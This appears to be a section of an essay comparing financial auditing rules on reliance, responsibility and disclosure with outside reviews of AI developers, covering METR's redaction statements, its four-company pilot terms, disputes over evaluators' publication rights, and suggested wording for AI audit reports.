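Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organization to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one in July 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. If such a body tested every major model itself, auditors could use its results much as they use a report on a payroll processor's controls.

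## Who answers for relied-on work and what the report must disclose

Someone has to sign the conclusion of an AI audit, whatever evidence the auditor accepts from the developer. In financial auditing, the auditor who signs is responsible for the whole opinion, including the parts that rely on a specialist's work, and a clean report normally doesn't mention the specialist. Reviews of AI developers have no settled rules on responsibility or disclosure, and their readers often need to know what the reviewer accepted without checking.

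### Why a clean report leaves out the specialist

If an appraiser hired by the auditor finds the company's valuation of its $120 million office building reasonable, the auditor can use that finding but is still solely responsible for the audit opinion.

Under the FRC's version of ISA 620, the auditor may not refer to the appraiser in a report with a clean opinion unless a law or regulation requires it, as some do in the public sector. Even then, the auditor must state that the reference does not reduce their own responsibility. A reference might lead some readers to think that the appraiser shared responsibility for the opinion, and others to think that the auditor had doubts about the building.

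In Britain, the auditor of a listed company or other public interest entity must tell the company's audit committee about any outside specialist they used and confirm that they checked the specialist's independence.

The rule is different when the opinion isn't clean. If the appraiser values the building at $100 million and the company refuses to change its figure, the auditor may mention the appraiser to explain the objection. The auditor may need the appraiser's permission, so the FRC suggests that they settle this when they agree on the work.

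Even when the auditor is solely responsible for the opinion, other firms can be sued over their own work. For example, after Colonial Bank failed, its auditor, PwC, and Crowe, which had provided its internal audit, both paid settlements.

### How US auditors can divide responsibility

US rules let a lead auditor divide responsibility with another accounting firm that has audited part of the company. Suppose the wholesaler has $500 million in assets, and a local firm audits a foreign subsidiary that holds $100 million of them. The lead auditor can supervise the local firm and answer for its work, or divide responsibility under the PCAOB's *AS 1206* by naming the local firm in the report and disclosing that it audited 20% of the assets. In the PCAOB's sample wording, the lead auditor's opinion on the subsidiary is "based solely on the report of" the other firm.

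The lead auditor can do this only if the local firm confirms in writing that it is independent and licensed, and that it followed PCAOB standards. The lead auditor must also establish that the firm knows the relevant US rules. If the firm played a substantial role in the audit, it must be registered with the PCAOB. The lead auditor remains responsible for checking how the company combined the subsidiary's accounts with its own, including any sales between the two.

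If the lead auditor doubts the local firm's qualifications or its audit, they cannot divide responsibility with that firm. They then have to do the necessary work on the subsidiary themselves, give a qualified opinion, decline to give an opinion, or withdraw.

Naming the other firm shows who audited which part and does not qualify the opinion, as the PCAOB's *AS 1205* explained. AS 1206 replaced that standard for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2024, according to a CAQ alert for auditors (2024).

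An auditor can't divide responsibility with an appraiser in this way, because the appraiser only valued one building, while the local firm carried out a full audit of the subsidiary and issued its own opinion under the same standards. Most outside tests of AI models are closer to the appraisal. If a testing firm examined whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an AI auditor could name the firm to show readers where the evidence came from. But the auditor would still have to answer for the decision to rely on that evidence, because the firm gave no audit opinion and the two share no auditing standard.

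### When a company refuses to provide evidence

If a specialist's work is inadequate, the auditor can ask for more work, carry out other procedures or hire a second specialist. If the evidence is still insufficient, the auditor may have to modify the opinion under ISA 705, the international standard on opinions that are not clean. The same standard applies when a company refuses to provide evidence.

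Suppose the company won't show the auditor the leases on its office building, and the auditor can't verify the rents in any other way. The result depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect:

- If the company has $2 billion in assets, the building could be materially overvalued, but readers could still rely on the rest of the accounts. The auditor gives a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of this one matter.
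- If the building is nearly all the company owns, an error could make the accounts as a whole misleading. The auditor declines to give an opinion, which auditors call a disclaimer.

The PCAOB's AS 3105 also provides for both outcomes. When the company itself has imposed a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. This is stricter than the treatment of records lost in a fire, for example, and with good reason, since a company that hides its leases may be hiding other things too.

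### What readers of an AI review can't assume

A reader can look up the auditing standards to learn what work supports a clean audit opinion. But if a reviewer agrees with an AI developer's risk report, the reader can't tell from the agreement alone whether the reviewer reran the tests or only read about them. For a similar reason, the IAASB requires every limited-assurance report to summarize the procedures performed.

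AI reviews also involve secrets that reviews of a company's accounts usually don't. A developer may withhold evidence from the reviewer, which limits what the reviewer can conclude. Or it may show the reviewer the evidence but not allow its publication, so readers can't check the reviewer's conclusion. The reviewer should state in the report which of these happened.

### METR's redaction statements

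METR has varied in how much it discloses about redactions. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR (2025) described the evidence it had received, marked the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence, and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In its May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) had no objection to how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave other evidence out.

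The redactions mattered most in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR published a summary of that description instead. According to KSL, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speedup.

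METR opened the public version with a redaction statement, which appears in German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but METR stated that the table or the text accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

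METR acknowledged that this was not enough for readers to judge the evidence themselves. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment much more than ideal, given how important the questions were.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

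The argument is plausible, since METR was studying the danger of faster AI development. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose each one serves. Someone else with access to the full report could check METR's reading of it. Thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary.

### The terms of the four-company pilot

Early in 2026, METR ran a trial assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report.

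The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement for METR, which had needed company approval for some earlier evaluation reports. Each company received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

The companies otherwise had a lot of control. Any of them could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six developers join such a trial and the two with the most worrying evidence leave. A report on the other four could be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is, and readers would not know that anyone had left. By contrast, a listed US company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it.

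The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Its redaction statement therefore means that the companies removed nothing else METR considered highly relevant. They did remove some interesting supporting details that the report doesn't mention.

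METR also explained how its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it made METR selective about which redactions to dispute. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Leaving out weak claims is normally good editing, but it biases a report toward the company if the reviewer cuts claims that would embarrass the company and keeps equally weak ones that flatter it. METR doesn't explain how it treated weak favorable claims. It stands by its conclusions, but it describes the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

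### The dispute over publication rights

OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving them the right to publish. But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to its systems. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

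CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators on October 15. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can only require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator program, and the redaction rights in that assessment were broader.

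| Arrangement | Company's power over publication | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | No approval of the final text, but a company could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
| November 2026 assessment | No control over METR's overall conclusions about risk | Any non-public information | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended on them |
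| Anthropic's first tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Anthropic must approve publication | Anything, since it can withhold approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | No veto | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether the evaluator thinks the redactions were justified |

A developer can influence a report in ways that a redaction statement doesn't cover. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident, as well as removing non-public information. The researchers said that their main conclusions had not changed. But a reader told only about the redactions would not have known that OpenAI had also influenced the emphasis. A review should therefore disclose any significant edits the developer asked for, including those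 that removed no facts.

### Model wording for an AI audit report

An AI auditor could accept full responsibility for its conclusion, as a financial auditor does, and also disclose what that conclusion is based on, as METR does. The wording below is a suggestion that no standard setter has adopted. It uses the earlier hypothetical audit, in which the developer reports a hacking score of 40 out of 100 and its use of computing power.

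**Result accepted.** The auditor checked the computing figure against records but did not measure it.

> The developer reports that it used 1.2 million chip-days to train the model, three times as many as for the previous model. We did not measure this independently. We recalculated the total from the developer's job logs, compared it with the data center's bills, and found no material difference. The developer confirmed in writing that the logs are complete, but our work might not reveal a training run that the developer left out. Our conclusion would be the same if the true figure were twice as high.

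Readers can see from the last sentence how much depends on the figure. An auditor who can't truthfully write such a sentence should probably have done more than check the records.

**Sample repeated.** Suppose the auditor regrades half of the recorded failures and then gives the model 50 new tasks, of which it solves 21.

> The developer reports that the model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer's policy requires additional safeguards at 50%. We chose 30 of the 60 recorded failures at random, regraded them and found no errors. We then ran the model on 50 new tasks of similar difficulty, and it solved 21. Across all 150 tasks, the model scored about 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 49%. We conclude that the score is below 50% with the developer's tools and token budget. We did not test whether a larger budget would raise it.

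This supports a conclusion about the developer's test, but the auditor would need to run the model with a larger budget to determine what an attacker with more money could do.

**Evidence withheld.** In this version, the developer refuses to hand over the hacking transcripts or let the auditor run the model.

> We asked for the transcripts of all 100 hacking tasks and for access to the model. The developer refused both requests, citing the confidentiality of its testing tools. We could not confirm the reported score in any other way, so we give no conclusion on whether the model is below the 50% limit. This does not mean we believe the score is wrong.

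If the rest of the audit doesn't depend on the score, the auditor can still give a conclusion on the other matters, much like a qualified opinion. If the developer's whole case for releasing the model depends on the score, the auditor should add, "Because of this, we give no conclusion on whether the model is safe to release."

The auditor needs different wording if they saw the transcripts but can't publish them:

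> We read all 100 transcripts. At the developer's request, we have removed our description of them from this report. Our conclusion depends on the transcripts, and readers cannot check it without them. We believe the developer had good reason to withhold 12 of the transcripts, but not the other 88.

An auditor should secure the right to publish such statements before starting work, because a developer with the power to approve the report could otherwise delete the sentence about the missing transcripts.
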